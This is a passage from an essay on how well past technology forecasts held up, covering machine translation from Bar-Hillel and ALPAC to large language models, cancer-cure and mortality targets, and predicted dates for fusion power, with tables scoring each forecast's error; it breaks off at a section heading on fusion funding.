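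### "The box was in the pen"

Bar-Hillel toured the American laboratories in late 1958. His report, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), describes a widespread feeling that a working system was "just around the corner". He thought this was an understandable illusion, because researchers had solved many problems quickly without noticing that they were the easy ones. Erwin Reifler of the University of Washington, for example, had said in 1957 that the remaining linguistic problems would not take very long to solve. He had also promised that within about two years there would be a machine that could read a printed page. In 1959 the best estimate Bar-Hillel knew of was that such a machine was still five years away.

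Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made his famous argument in a 1960 appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. In his example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel assumes that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure for small children. Any competent reader knows the box was in the playpen, and a translator into most languages has to know it too, because the two meanings need different words.

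Bar-Hillel then asked how the reader knows which kind of pen is meant. Weaver's answer was to look at more of the surrounding words, but nothing in the passage mentions the size of anything. Readers rely on knowing that a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a fountain pen. Bar-Hillel argued that Weaver was right that a whole book makes its words unambiguous, but only for the intelligent readers it was written for. Counting neighbouring words does not help much, because "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words, yet "pen" probably means something different in each.

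Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that someone could give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end, and no machine could store all those facts. He accepted that a machine might infer them instead, but nobody had a serious proposal for making it draw the right inference at the right moment.

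Bar-Hillel did not know how often such sentences occur, and he accepted that a whole scientific article might contain none. But if they occur at all, he argued, a translation service that promises human quality will need a human editor. He also disagreed that researchers were nearly there. Cutting the possible versions of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty still leaves four words with three possible meanings each. He expected the last 20% of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80%.

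Bar-Hillel was right about the last 20% and right that good translation requires knowledge of the world. His argument about the encyclopedia was weak. Nobody in 1960 knew how to give a machine such knowledge, which was a good reason to expect no solution soon but did not show that there would never be one. Bar-Hillel moved between these two conclusions. In the appendix he ruled out high-quality automatic translation for "the foreseeable future", but in the main article he thought he had almost proved it unattainable "altogether". Bar-Hillel (1962) went further and wrote that the quality of automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts.

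Others in the field found the argument persuasive. Oettinger (1963), who worked on machine translation at Harvard, agreed with its main outlines and blamed the popularity of full automation on "over-zealous propagandists" and the wishful thinking of potential users.

### The ALPAC report

In 1964 the American agencies paying for the research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as producing useful text without human translation or editing. By that definition, nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine. When Georgetown tried to produce useful output in 1962, after eight years of work, it had to use human editors, and the result took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation.

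ALPAC printed translations of the same Russian article on space biology by four systems of the time. One translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". Another turned the cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics", because the Russian words have both meanings. ALPAC then printed some of the 1954 sentences, which were easier to read than the output of ten years later, and called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins objects that the comparison was invalid because the 1954 system was a showcase built for a handful of sentences. This objection is slightly unfair to ALPAC, which had itself pointed out that the earlier text was simple or selected.

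The committee also had test results showing that people reading unedited machine translations of Russian physics papers were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than people reading human translations, and scored 29% lower on comprehension. These losses were serious, but the translations were still useful. The economic case was worse, because machine translation with editing cost the US Air Force $36 per thousand Russian words, while outside contractors charged $33. There was no shortage of translators either, since about 500 were registered as looking for work with the employment service in Washington, which had no full-time vacancies for them.

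ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended spending on linguistics as a science and on practical aids for human translators. According to Hutchins, in *Machine Translation*, the report effectively ended most research funding for the next decade. Nelson (1967), in *Science*, found only a few American institutions still running projects, including the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA.

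The cuts may have helped make the forecast come true, as the cuts to NASA's budget did for forecasts about Mars. But they probably did not delay good translation by long. The methods that eventually worked needed far more computer memory and electronic text than anyone could have bought in 1966, and other industries paid for most of both.

### What the early forecasters could have foreseen

Around 1990, researchers at IBM began to translate by statistics instead of hand-written rules. To translate a French sentence *f*, their program looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

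P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*)

The first term is the probability that someone would write *e* in English, which the researchers estimated by counting short sequences of words. The second is the probability that *e* would turn into *f*, which they estimated from the Canadian parliament's records in English and French. This is Weaver's code-breaking, with French as the coded form of English. History of Information's *The Origin of Statistical Machine Translation* notes that people have called his memorandum the origin of the method. In 1951, Bar-Hillel said that an automatic translator would need two things, one of which was counts of word sequences. By 1960, though, he was warning his colleagues that they overestimated statistics.

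The other item on Bar-Hillel's 1951 list was the learning organ. Between 2014 and 2016, researchers replaced the separate statistical parts with a single neural network, a program that adjusts millions of internal numbers as it trains on sentences paired with their translations. Google moved its translation service to such a network in 2016. Bar-Hillel had written in 1960 that he did not believe machines unable to learn would ever produce high-quality translations consistently. People quote this much less often than his "box in the pen" example, but it was the better forecast. He did not predict when learning machines would be good enough, and he had no way of knowing.

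The idea behind large language models is harder to find in the early literature. Engineers train these models mainly to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text, and the ability to translate is largely a by-product. They also learn enough about playpens and toy boxes to translate Bar-Hillel's passage correctly. He had assumed that people would have to compile the encyclopedia for the machine, and neither he nor Weaver suggested that a machine might learn most of it from text. An informed forecaster in the 1950s could therefore have outlined the first two methods but would have been surprised by the third. The forecaster could not have dated the first two without knowing how much text and computing they would need.

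### Scoring the forecasts

By 2016 forecasters had much better evidence. That year, in a survey better known for its questions about human-level AI, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers when machines would translate about as well as a person fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation. The question covered most types of text and most popular languages. The median date was 2024.

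That forecast looks good. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest in which people judge the output of competing systems. In 2024 its organisers reported that large language models had become widespread but that translation was not yet solved. In 2025 they chose harder material and gave the systems whole documents to translate, because they thought easy tests were no longer worth running. The contest compares the systems with professional translators, a higher standard than the survey's untrained bilingual. Large language models can now translate ordinary text between major languages well enough that most readers don't need an editor to correct it. They are weaker in languages with little text to learn from, and people still sensibly check translations of contracts and medical instructions.

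To score the forecasts, we need arrival dates. For the loose reading, 1964 is reasonable. By then, according to Hutchins (2014), systems at the US Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Euratom centre in Italy were meeting many readers' needs for quick information, although the output was poor and the Air Force edited its version. For the strict reading and the survey's question, 2023 is a fair estimate, since large language models became good at many languages and kinds of text at once at about that time. The strict date could easily be a few years later.

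| Forecast | Year named | Arrival | Temporal error | 30% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dostert, 1954, loose reading | 1959 | 1964 | +5 | wrong |
| Dostert, 1954, strict reading | 1959 | 2023 | +64 | wrong |
| Hurd, 1954, loose reading | 1957–1959 | 1964 | +6 | wrong |
| Hurd, 1954, strict reading | 1957–1959 | 2023 | +65 | wrong |
| AI researchers, 2016 | 2024 | 2023 | −1 | right |

Dostert's forecast fails even on the loose reading, because a five-year horizon allows an error of only a year and a half. The loose reading is also generous to him. The systems of 1964 mostly translated Russian technical writing for specialists, not "several languages", and the general public couldn't get free translations of any text they chose until 1997, when the search engine AltaVista offered them on the web. The success of the researchers' 2016 forecast is less certain than it appears in the table. With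 a horizon of eight years, the forecast is right if the event came between 2022 and 2026. Anyone who thinks the neural systems of 2018 already matched an untrained bilingual would give it an error of −6 years and mark it wrong.

The sceptics gave no dates, so they are not in the table. On the strict reading, Bar-Hillel's "foreseeable future" and ALPAC's "no immediate or predictable prospect" held for more than half a century, but Bar-Hillel's "never" did not. On the loose reading, ALPAC's report was arguably already wrong when it was published. Perhaps the best forecast of the period came from Victor Yngve, who had taken over from Bar-Hillel at MIT. In a letter printed in the report, he said he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, but that researchers first needed basic knowledge they did not have, and that it was "anybody's guess" how long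 that would take.

The 1954 demonstration seems to have made forecasts worse. The forecasts that followed were more precise, but all gave dates that were too early. Nobody had named a year before the demonstration, so there are no earlier errors for comparison. The demonstration may not have changed many experts' minds. Dostert had been an enthusiast since 1952, Bar-Hillel held the same opinion before and after, and other research groups were dismissive. It most impressed journalists and funders, who could not easily tell a general method from a well-prepared sample.

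Researchers learned much more from running their systems on articles nobody had picked for them. Yngve and ALPAC had seen ten years of such attempts and did not expect quick success. The researchers surveyed in 2016 had also seen machines translate ordinary text, with results that improved every year.

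## Cancer cures: forecasts for a target with no single end point

Cancer is a family of more than a hundred diseases in which cells multiply out of control, so no single event could settle the date of a cure the way Apollo 11 settled the date of the Moon landing. Someone who forecasts a cure may mean remission, long survival, lower mortality or, most strictly, an end to cancer deaths. In remission, the signs of disease disappear but may come back. Long survival usually means being alive five years after diagnosis. Mortality is the number of deaths a year per 100,000 people, adjusted for age because old people get more cancer. "General immunization", which experts forecast for RAND in 1964, is similarly vague.

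These measures can move in different directions. In Canada, the number of cancer deaths has risen steadily, although age-adjusted death rates for most cancers peaked decades ago (Warkentin, Ruan and colleagues, 2024, *Progress in site-specific cancer mortality in Canada over the last 70 years*). Survival rates can also improve without anybody living longer. Suppose a woman has a tumour that will kill her at 70 whatever her doctors do. If she is diagnosed at 67, after noticing symptoms, she dies three years later. If screening finds the tumour at 64, she counts as a five-year survivor but still dies at 70. Age-adjusted mortality does not have this flaw, so it is the fairest measure for most of the forecasts below.

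### Farber's remissions

In the 1940s acute leukaemia, a cancer of the blood-forming cells, killed most affected children within a few months. Sidney Farber, a pathologist in Boston, suspected that drugs that block folic acid, a vitamin cells need to copy their DNA, might slow it. He and his colleagues gave such drugs to sixteen dying children. Ten clearly improved and six did not respond. Their June 1948 paper described the five who did best, on a drug called aminopterin. It called the remissions temporary, and the leukaemia did come back.

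Farber's result is a reasonable choice for the first partial demonstration, but earlier treatments could also qualify. Surgeons had long been cutting out tumours that had not spread, and radiation had cured some cancers of the skin and cervix. If the target is curing any cancer at all, the prototype arrived well before 1948. But a surgeon has to know where the tumour is, and most people who die of cancer have tumours in several places. A drug travels through the whole body, which is why people who spoke of "the cure" usually had a drug in mind. Pochedly notes in a history of the aminopterin trial that another drug, nitrogen mustard, had worked against lymphomas (cancers of the lymphatic system) before Farber's trial, which encouraged doctors to try drugs on leukaemia.

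Forecasts made before 1948 that gave a date for a cancer cure are hard to trace to an original source. Cancer therefore provides little evidence about forecasts made before a partial demonstration, but a good deal about those made after one.

### A cure by 1976

In December 1969, five months after Apollo 11, a group of campaigners supported by Farber bought full-page newspaper advertisements telling President Nixon that he could cure cancer. They suggested doing so by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. In December 1971, Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, which gave the National Cancer Institute (NCI) more money and independence but set no date for a cure.

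Cancer mortality kept rising long after 1976. *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer* (Jemal, Ward and Thun, 2010) reports that the death rate among American men rose from 249 per 100,000 in 1970 to 280 in 1990, and among women from 163 in 1970 to 175 in 1991. Much of the rise was lung cancer in people who had started smoking decades earlier, and laboratory research could not have prevented those cases within five years.

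In *Cancer Undefeated*, Bailar (1997) calculated that the overall cancer death rate was still 6% higher in 1994 than in 1970. Critics of Bailar's earlier work had objected that doctors were not yet using the latest research, and that a single figure for all cancers is meaningless. The first objection holds up fairly well, since cancer mortality has fallen since the early 1990s. The second is also reasonable, but it applies equally to promises to cure cancer as a whole.

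The campaigners' comparison with Apollo was misleading. When Kennedy set his deadline in 1961, engineers already understood the physics of a trip to the Moon. In 1971 biologists had not yet identified any human gene that causes cancer, and much of the new money therefore had to fund basic research into the disease.

### Halving the death rate

In the mid-1980s the NCI set the more precise goal of cutting cancer mortality to half its 1980 level by 2000. *The Next Fifteen Years*, published by the Association of Community Cancer Centers, describes the plan as "full and rapid application of existing knowledge" of prevention, screening and treatment. The plan required no new invention, but it was uncertain whether people would stop smoking, change their diets and turn up for tests.

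In 1992 Alfred Haynes, who chaired the institute's advisers on prevention, called the objectives "very motivating and useful, but they were wishful thinking", according to The Cancer Letter's *Year 2000 Goals Were Valuable, Need Reassessment, Advisors Tell NCI* (1992). He was right. The cancer death rate fell about 3%, from about 208 per 100,000 in 1980 to the 200.8 that the Department of Health and Human Services gives for 1999.

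In 1996 the American Cancer Society, a charity, set its own goal of a 50% fall in cancer mortality between 1990 and 2015. Tim Byers and other epidemiologists worked out the figure from what they then knew about prevention, early detection and treatment, according to *Cancer Mortality ACS Adjusts Its Goals* (2016). Mortality had peaked only about five years before the goal was set, so there was hardly any trend to extend. Byers, Wender and colleagues assessed the result themselves in *The American Cancer Society challenge goal to reduce US cancer mortality* (2016) and found that mortality had fallen 26%, about half the goal. Pharmacy Times' *ACS Cancer Mortality Reduction Goal Falls Short* gives the fall as 32% for men and 22% for women.

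The society based its next goal on measured trends. According to an American Cancer Society press release, cancer mortality fell between 2001 and 2015 by 1.5% a year in the whole population and by 2.6% a year among college graduates. Over twenty years those rates compound to falls of 26% and 41%. The society chose a goal of 40% by 2035, which in effect requires the whole country to match the graduates' pace. This goal is much easier to judge than the 1996 goal because one group has already shown that the pace is possible.

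### "We will not fail!"

In 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, a cancer surgeon who ran the NCI, proposed the boldest official target, which was to eliminate suffering and death due to cancer by 2015. Miller (2003) calls this a "challenge goal" in *2015*, an interview for the institute's newsletter. The goal could be met without curing everyone, because patients whose cancer was held in check for life would also count as successes.

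His supporters argued that new knowledge of genes and molecules had made the old trend a bad guide to future progress. CancerNetwork's *Progress With a Purpose* attributed the doubts partly to people judging the pace of progress "through the prism of the 20th century". Trends do break, so the argument cannot be dismissed in principle. But by 2003 the new knowledge had produced only a few drugs that worked very well, each against a small group of cancers.

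In 2015 cancer killed about 596,000 Americans, more than in 2003. A year later von Eschenbach called the announcement the biggest mistake of his life, according to *Andrew von Eschenbach and the Cancer Cure* (2016), though he still thought the idea was right and blamed how he had presented it.

| Target | Deadline | Result at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigners, 1969: conquer cancer | 1976 | Mortality still rising |
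| NCI, mid-1980s: mortality 50% below 1980 | 2000 | About 3–4% below |
| American Cancer Society, 1996: mortality 50% below 1990 | 2015 | 26% below |
| NCI, 2003: no suffering or death from cancer | 2015 | About 596,000 deaths |

Progress since then has been gradual. *Cancer Statistics 2026* (Siegel et al., 2026) projects 626,140 American cancer deaths this year. Mortality fell 34% between 1991 and 2023, according to The ASCO Post's *ACS Report Shows 5-Year Survival Rate for All Cancers Combined*. If it keeps falling by 1.5% a year, it will reach half its 1990 level in the early 2040s, more than 25 years after the society's deadline. Five-year survival looks better, having risen from about half in the mid-1970s to 70%, according to Scientific American's *70 Percent of Cancer Patients Now Survive at Least Five Years*, though earlier diagnosis accounts for some of the gain.

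### Goals and predictions

Scoring these targets as forecasts may seem unfair. A forecaster claims that an event is likely, whereas someone who sets a goal promises only to try, and may choose a target they expect to miss because it will make people work harder. The American Cancer Society used its goal to guide its spending and measure its progress. A 26% fall is disappointing by that measure, but it does not show that anyone held a false belief.

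Money also complicates the question. The Cancer Letter's *NCI Details How Year 2000 Goal Can Be Reached* presented the 1980s goal with an annual budget of nearly $1.5 billion in 1986 and over $2 billion by 1990. This makes the goal a programme timetable, and NCI could always say that it never got the funds. The October 2003 document in which von Eschenbach (2003) gave the 2015 date and promised "We will not fail!" was also a budget request.

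But he had also told his advisory board that June, "We do not believe that it's an unrealistic expectation", according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Defends Goal To Eliminate Suffering, Death From Cancer By 2015* (2003). That made the goal a prediction, and it is fair to mark it wrong. The 1980s goal is less clearly a prediction, because the institute's leaders believed that the country could halve mortality, which is weaker than believing that it would.

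An organisation can avoid the confusion by publishing a forecast next to the goal. Banik, Ruan and colleagues did this for Canada in *Shooting for the Moon*. They took a 50% cut in cancer mortality by 2050 as the goal, then estimated that existing measures could prevent only about 30% of cancer deaths by then. The gap shows readers how much of the goal depends on discoveries that nobody has made.

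Modest goals for reducing cancer deaths have been met, though not always on time. The US government's Healthy People 2000 programme aimed to lower the cancer death rate from about 133 per 100,000 when it began to 130 by 2000, using an older method of age adjustment. The country reached that target in 1995. The Department of Health and Human Services then set a target of cutting the rate by 21% between 1999 and 2010. The rate had fallen by about 14% by 2010 and reached the target in 2015.

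### The cancers that became curable

While the general forecasts failed, doctors learned to cure several cancers. By the mid-1970s, more than half of American children with the most common form of leukaemia survived at least five years, and about nine in ten do now. In the 1960s, doctors began to cure advanced Hodgkin lymphoma with combinations of four drugs. In the 1970s, the drug cisplatin raised the cure rate for metastatic testicular cancer from about one in ten to well over half. Barnett Rosenberg, a biophysicist, had discovered cisplatin's effect on cells by accident while passing electric current through bacteria.

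Arithmetic shows why Farber's remissions ended and why drug combinations did better. A child with leukaemia may have a trillion cancerous cells at diagnosis. Suppose one cell in a million resists a given drug. One drug then leaves a million cells alive, too few for a doctor to see but enough for the cancer to return. If resistance to a second drug arises independently, one cell in a trillion resists both, so about one cell survives. A third drug would almost certainly kill it.

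In 1970 there was an argument for expecting the method to work against other cancers. It did work against some other lymphomas and several childhood tumours, but it mostly failed against the common adult cancers once they had spread. Part of the reason is that cells resistant to one drug are often resistant to others. ACCC reports that by the mid-1980s researchers had found families of genes involved in drug resistance, which use the same enzymes that protect animals from natural carcinogens. A cell with such a defence may survive several drugs, so adding a third or fourth helps much less than it would if resistance to each drug were independent. About 13% of Americans with pancreatic cancer now survive five years.

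The successes were also a poor reference class. Childhood leukaemia, Hodgkin lymphoma and testicular cancer make up only about 1% of new American cases, and researchers knew about these successes first because these cancers responded to drugs. Someone in 1975 who estimated the chances for lung cancer from those three would have made the same kind of mistake as the journalists who judged machine translation by sentences its designers had picked. Success in one cancer raised the chances for others that grew and responded in similar ways, but it gave very little information about when the rest would follow.

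### How well cancer specialists forecast

None of the forecasts described so far included a probability, but psychologists and doctors have collected probability forecasts on much smaller questions. A useful baseline for judging them is a Brier score of 0.25, which anyone can get by answering 50% every time.

Researchers tend to be too optimistic about their own trials, even though they know more about them than anyone else. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* reports a survey, begun in 2013, of people running medical trials. On average they gave their trials a 59.6% chance of a positive main result, but 43.3% of the first hundred or so to report had one. Their Brier score for this question was 0.25, no better than always guessing 50%. They did worst on whether the trial would finish on time, where their score of 0.52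 was much worse than guessing 50% would have given.

Forecasts about laboratory experiments gave a similar result, though on a tiny sample. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* collected cancer researchers' forecasts of whether other laboratories could repeat six well-known experiments. On average, they gave each repeat a 75% chance of a statistically significant result. None of the first five succeeded. If the five were independent and the true chance was 75%, five failures would happen about once in a thousand times. Specialists in the exact topic were less accurate than other researchers. The first five may have been unlucky. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports that the full project repeated 50 experiments from 23 papers, and that about 40% of the positive effects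 held up, which is still far below 75%.

Oncologists do much better when they predict how long a patient will live. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, they estimated the survival of 102 people with incurable cancer. Exactly half lived at least as long as the oncologist's middle estimate, 10% died sooner than the estimate for the unluckiest tenth, and 17% lived longer than the estimate for the luckiest tenth. The forecasts also partly distinguished patients who lived longer from those who died sooner, with a correlation of 0.60 between predicted and actual survival, but they were imprecise for any one person.

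The most likely explanation is that oncologists get more practice. An oncologist sees hundreds of similar patients and usually learns within a few years how each one fared, whereas the head of a cancer institute makes one forecast about the end of cancer and finds out whether it was right after leaving the job.

### "Relics of the past"

The latest forecasts come from people who build AI. On 10 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic began marketing its shares with a video in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the founders were more careful in their letter to investors, where they described AI as "potentially curing" such diseases. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI research, has also spoken of an "end of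 disease" within about ten years, according to *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* (Shrivastav).

Amodei's claim is easier to examine in his October 2024 essay, which made the timeline conditional on powerful AI arriving first, as EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out. Amodei argued that such AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years, and suggested that cancer deaths might fall by 95% or more. He noted that mortality had been falling by about 2% a year. Even a century of decline at that rate would cut it by only 87%, so his figure requires AI to do more than fit a century of the current trend into a decade. For mortality to fall 95% within ten years, it would have to drop by about 26% a year.

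Many people in medicine responded with scorn. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called the timeline impossible. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, dismissed such projections as "complete BS" and said his company had evaluated about 50 AI firms, none of which had independently produced a viable drug. Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, made the older point that cancer is more than one disease. Leiden's objection is the weakest of these, because it relies on the performance of past systems and AI is improving quickly.

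Dave Ricks, the CEO of the drug company Eli Lilly, called the vision of AI curing cancer within a decade appealing but unlikely, according to IT之家's *礼来CEO回应“AI十年内攻克癌症* (2026), a Chinese news report. He said that there are large gaps in our knowledge of biology and that reliable evidence still has to come from randomised trials in people. These objections would apply even to a far better AI. Developing a drug usually takes 10 to 12 years, most of it testing. At that pace, a drug that an AI discovered in 2027 would reach patients between 2037 and 2039, after Amodei's decade had ended.

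The best reply is that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work. A trial needs thousands of patients and several years to detect a small benefit, but it can detect a large one quickly. Imatinib, a drug for one kind of leukaemia, went from its first patients in 1998 to American approval in 2001. If AI found many drugs as good as that, Ricks's bottleneck would matter much less. But they would have to work against dozens of different cancers, and the leukaemia that imatinib treats is unusual in depending largely on a single faulty protein.

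Amodei made his forecast while selling shares, much as von Eschenbach made his in a budget request, and both argued that a new kind of science had made the old pace irrelevant. According to *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei had said in August that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not delivered. The forecast could still be right. AI has changed far more since 2024 than cancer biology did in the years before 2003, and a forecaster who relied only on the record of failed cancer targets would be ignoring that.

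There is still little evidence that AI can cure cancer, though. Hassabis points to AlphaFold, an AI system that has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. These predictions help with an early step in finding drugs, but they are not a treatment. The equivalent of Farber's result would be an AI-designed drug that put a previously untreatable cancer into remission, even briefly. In childhood leukaemia, progress from brief remissions to curing most patients took more than 25 years.

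## Fusion power: seventy years of predicted dates

The goal of fusion power is a power station that puts more electricity into the grid than it takes out, which is easier to define than a cure for cancer. Nobody has built one, and according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (2026), no experiment has yet produced more electricity than its own facility uses. Physicists have predicted dates for fusion power since 1955 and made partial demonstrations since 1958, but there is still no prototype. Every predicted date that has passed was too early. Fusion researchers often reply that the dates depended on money that never came, and the budgets are detailed enough to check this.

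### What a fusion plant has to achieve

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other, so a magnetic reactor has to heat the fuel to about 100 million degrees, which turns it into a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their atoms. The plasma constantly loses heat, and in 1955 John Lawson, an engineer at Britain's Harwell laboratory, worked out how well a reactor must retain that heat.

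Two nuclei have to meet before they can fuse, so the heat from fusion grows with the square of the density *n*. The heat stored in the plasma grows only in proportion to *n*, and it leaks away over a typical time τ, the confinement time. The plasma keeps itself hot if fusion replaces the heat as fast as it leaks:

(*n*²/4) × ⟨σv⟩ × *E* ≥ 3*nT*/τ

Here *T* is the temperature in units of energy, ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily nuclei fuse at that temperature, and *E* is the part of each reaction's energy that stays in the plasma. Rearranging gives the Lawson criterion:

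*n* × τ ≥ 12*T* / (⟨σv⟩ × *E*)

At 100 million degrees the right-hand side is about 3 × 10¹⁴, with *n* in particles per cubic centimetre and τ in seconds. A reactor can meet the criterion by using a magnetic field to hold a plasma far thinner than air for a few seconds, or by using lasers to crush a pellet so hard that less than a billionth of a second is enough.

The energy gain, Q, is the fusion power divided by the power used to heat the plasma. Physicists call Q = 1 breakeven, but a power station needs a much higher Q. If a station turns 40% of its heat into electricity, and its heating system delivers half the electricity it draws to the plasma, each megawatt of heating takes two megawatts of electricity and produces 0.4 × (Q + 1) megawatts. These are equal at Q = 4, so the station needs a higher Q to run its magnets and pumps and have electricity left to sell.

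Lawson's criterion is a feasibility argument, though engineers learned much less from it about what to build than they did from the rocket equation. They could use it to find the value of *n* × τ they needed, but nobody could calculate what machine would produce that value, because τ depends on turbulence and instabilities that physicists had barely begun to study.

The main partial demonstrations are:

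| Year | Machine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Scylla, Los Alamos | Neutrons from a hot plasma, for a few millionths of a second |
| 1968 | T-3, Moscow | *n* × τ of about 10¹², some 300 times too low |
| 1997 | JET, England | 16 MW of fusion from 24 MW of heating, Q about 0.67 |
| 2022 | National Ignition Facility, California | 3.15 MJ of fusion from 2.05 MJ of laser light, Q about 1.5 |

Like T-3, JET is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber. In 2023 it set another record by producing 69 MJ in a single pulse of about five seconds. The American result of December 2022 was the first to pass breakeven, but the lasers drew about 300 MJ from the grid to deliver 2 MJ. In Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?*, Tammy Ma of the Livermore laboratory says the facility has achieved ignition ten times so far and was designed for national security research. Arianna Gleason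 of the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory notes that its lasers fire one to three times a day, while a power station would need about ten shots a second.

### Twenty years away, in 1955 and again in 1958

When American fusion research began in 1951, researchers estimated that they would need about $1 million and three or four years to learn whether a magnetic field could hold a hot plasma, according to *Starpower* (1987), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for Congress. By 1953 they had spent about that much and found the problem harder than expected.

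The best-known early date came from Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who was president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy in August 1955. In his opening address he predicted that "a method will be found" for releasing fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. Time's *The Atomic Future* reported this as "useful electric power" by 1975. Controlled release is an easier goal, which Scylla arguably met in 1958, whereas nobody has yet produced useful electric power from fusion. When reporters pressed him, Bhabha said he was being conservative and that fusion power might come even sooner.

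He reminded his audience that less than fifteen years had passed since Enrico Fermi's first fission reactor. The comparison was poor because Fermi's reactor worked at ordinary temperatures once he had stacked up enough uranium and graphite, and by 1955 the Soviet Union already had a small fission power station. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, was more careful. According to the newspaper report *Harnessing H-Power*, he called the problem "unprecedented in difficulty" and would not predict when anyone would solve it.

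According to a story in Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, somebody asked Bhabha at the next conference, a couple of years later, how long fusion would take now, and he replied, "Twenty minus two." If the story is true, he was one of the few people in fusion who didn't postpone their predicted date. But the next conference was three years later, so somebody may have changed the details.

In January 1958 Harwell announced results from ZETA, a large doughnut-shaped machine that was giving off neutrons, as fusion should. ITER's *Sixty years ago* describes how 400 reporters pressed John Cockcroft, the laboratory's director, until he said he was "90 percent certain" that the neutrons came from fusion. The *Daily Sketch* announced "A Sun of our own!", and Pease (2008) recalls in *The story of 'Britain's Sputnik'* that most newspapers promised electricity from seawater in 20 years. Even *Nature*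 congratulated the scientists on "the successful control of the thermonuclear reaction", in an editorial that Austin quotes.

Time reported that Harwell's new director, Basil Schonland, announced later that year that the neutrons came from fast nuclei hitting slow ones. Electric fields inside ZETA, rather than the heat of the plasma, had made some nuclei move fast enough to fuse. Accelerating nuclei this way takes far more energy than their collisions release, so a bigger ZETA would not have worked as a power station. *Fusion Research in the UK 1945-1960*, a history of the British programme that Lawson later co-wrote (Hendry and Lawson, 1993), has a chapter on these neutrons subtitled "Wild Surmise".

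The ZETA mistake hardly changed the forecasts. Bhabha had forecast twenty years before ZETA's results, and the newspapers gave the same figure because of them. Amasa Bishop, who had run the American programme, wrote in 1958 that with hard work and some luck it seemed reasonable to hope for a full-scale power-producing device "within the next decade or two". The best machines at the time fell short of the necessary *n* × τ by a factor of about 10,000, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

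### Rose's forecast and the 1976 plan

By the mid-1960s experts were more cautious, though the median date from the panel RAND polled in 1964 was still well before 2000. General Electric reviewed its own fusion research in 1965 and concluded that the chance of an economic fusion power station "in the foreseeable future is small". It closed the programme after the government refused to share the cost. General Electric's forecast has held for sixty years, although it included no date.

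In February 1968, David Rose, a nuclear engineer at MIT, told *Science News* that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might need another 20 to 30 years to reach the grid. That forecast puts fusion power between 1993 and 2003. *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* (Temming) reprints the item.

A few months later Soviet physicists announced the T-3 results. Many American scientists doubted them, so in 1969 a British team took its own instruments to Moscow and found that the tokamak worked even better than the Soviets had claimed. T-3 was a much sounder partial demonstration than ZETA, and American laboratories quickly built tokamaks of their own. The 1973 oil crisis also gave Congress a reason to fund them.

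The most careful forecast of the period is the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). It is a programme timetable with five versions, called Logics, which differ mainly in how fast the money arrives:

| Version | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Logic I, steady research | perhaps never | not given |
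| Logic II, moderate growth | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III, aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV, accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V, maximum effort | 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The planners' overall estimate was about $15 billion for a reactor between 1993 and 2005. Moving from Logic II to the faster Logic IV would save money because the programme would pay its scientists for fewer years. Under Logic III, an experimental reactor would be producing net electricity in the early 1990s. The planners said the dates depended on how optimistic one was about the physics and how much risk one accepted, and they allowed for a delay to 2004 if the first tokamak results were unclear.

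Here are the forecasts, with the error measured from the middle of the range where there is one:

| Forecast | Year named | Temporal error | 30% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhabha, 1955 | 1975 | at least +51 | wrong |
| Bishop, 1958 | 1968–1978 | at least +53 | wrong |
| Rose, 1968 | 1993–2003 | at least +28 | wrong |
| US plan, 1976, Logic III | 1998 | at least +28 | wrong, ignoring the condition |

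The later forecasts have smaller errors so far only because they named later years. All four errors are still growing by a year every year, so the table cannot show whether forecasters improved after the partial demonstrations of 1958 and 1968.

### Did the money fail to come?

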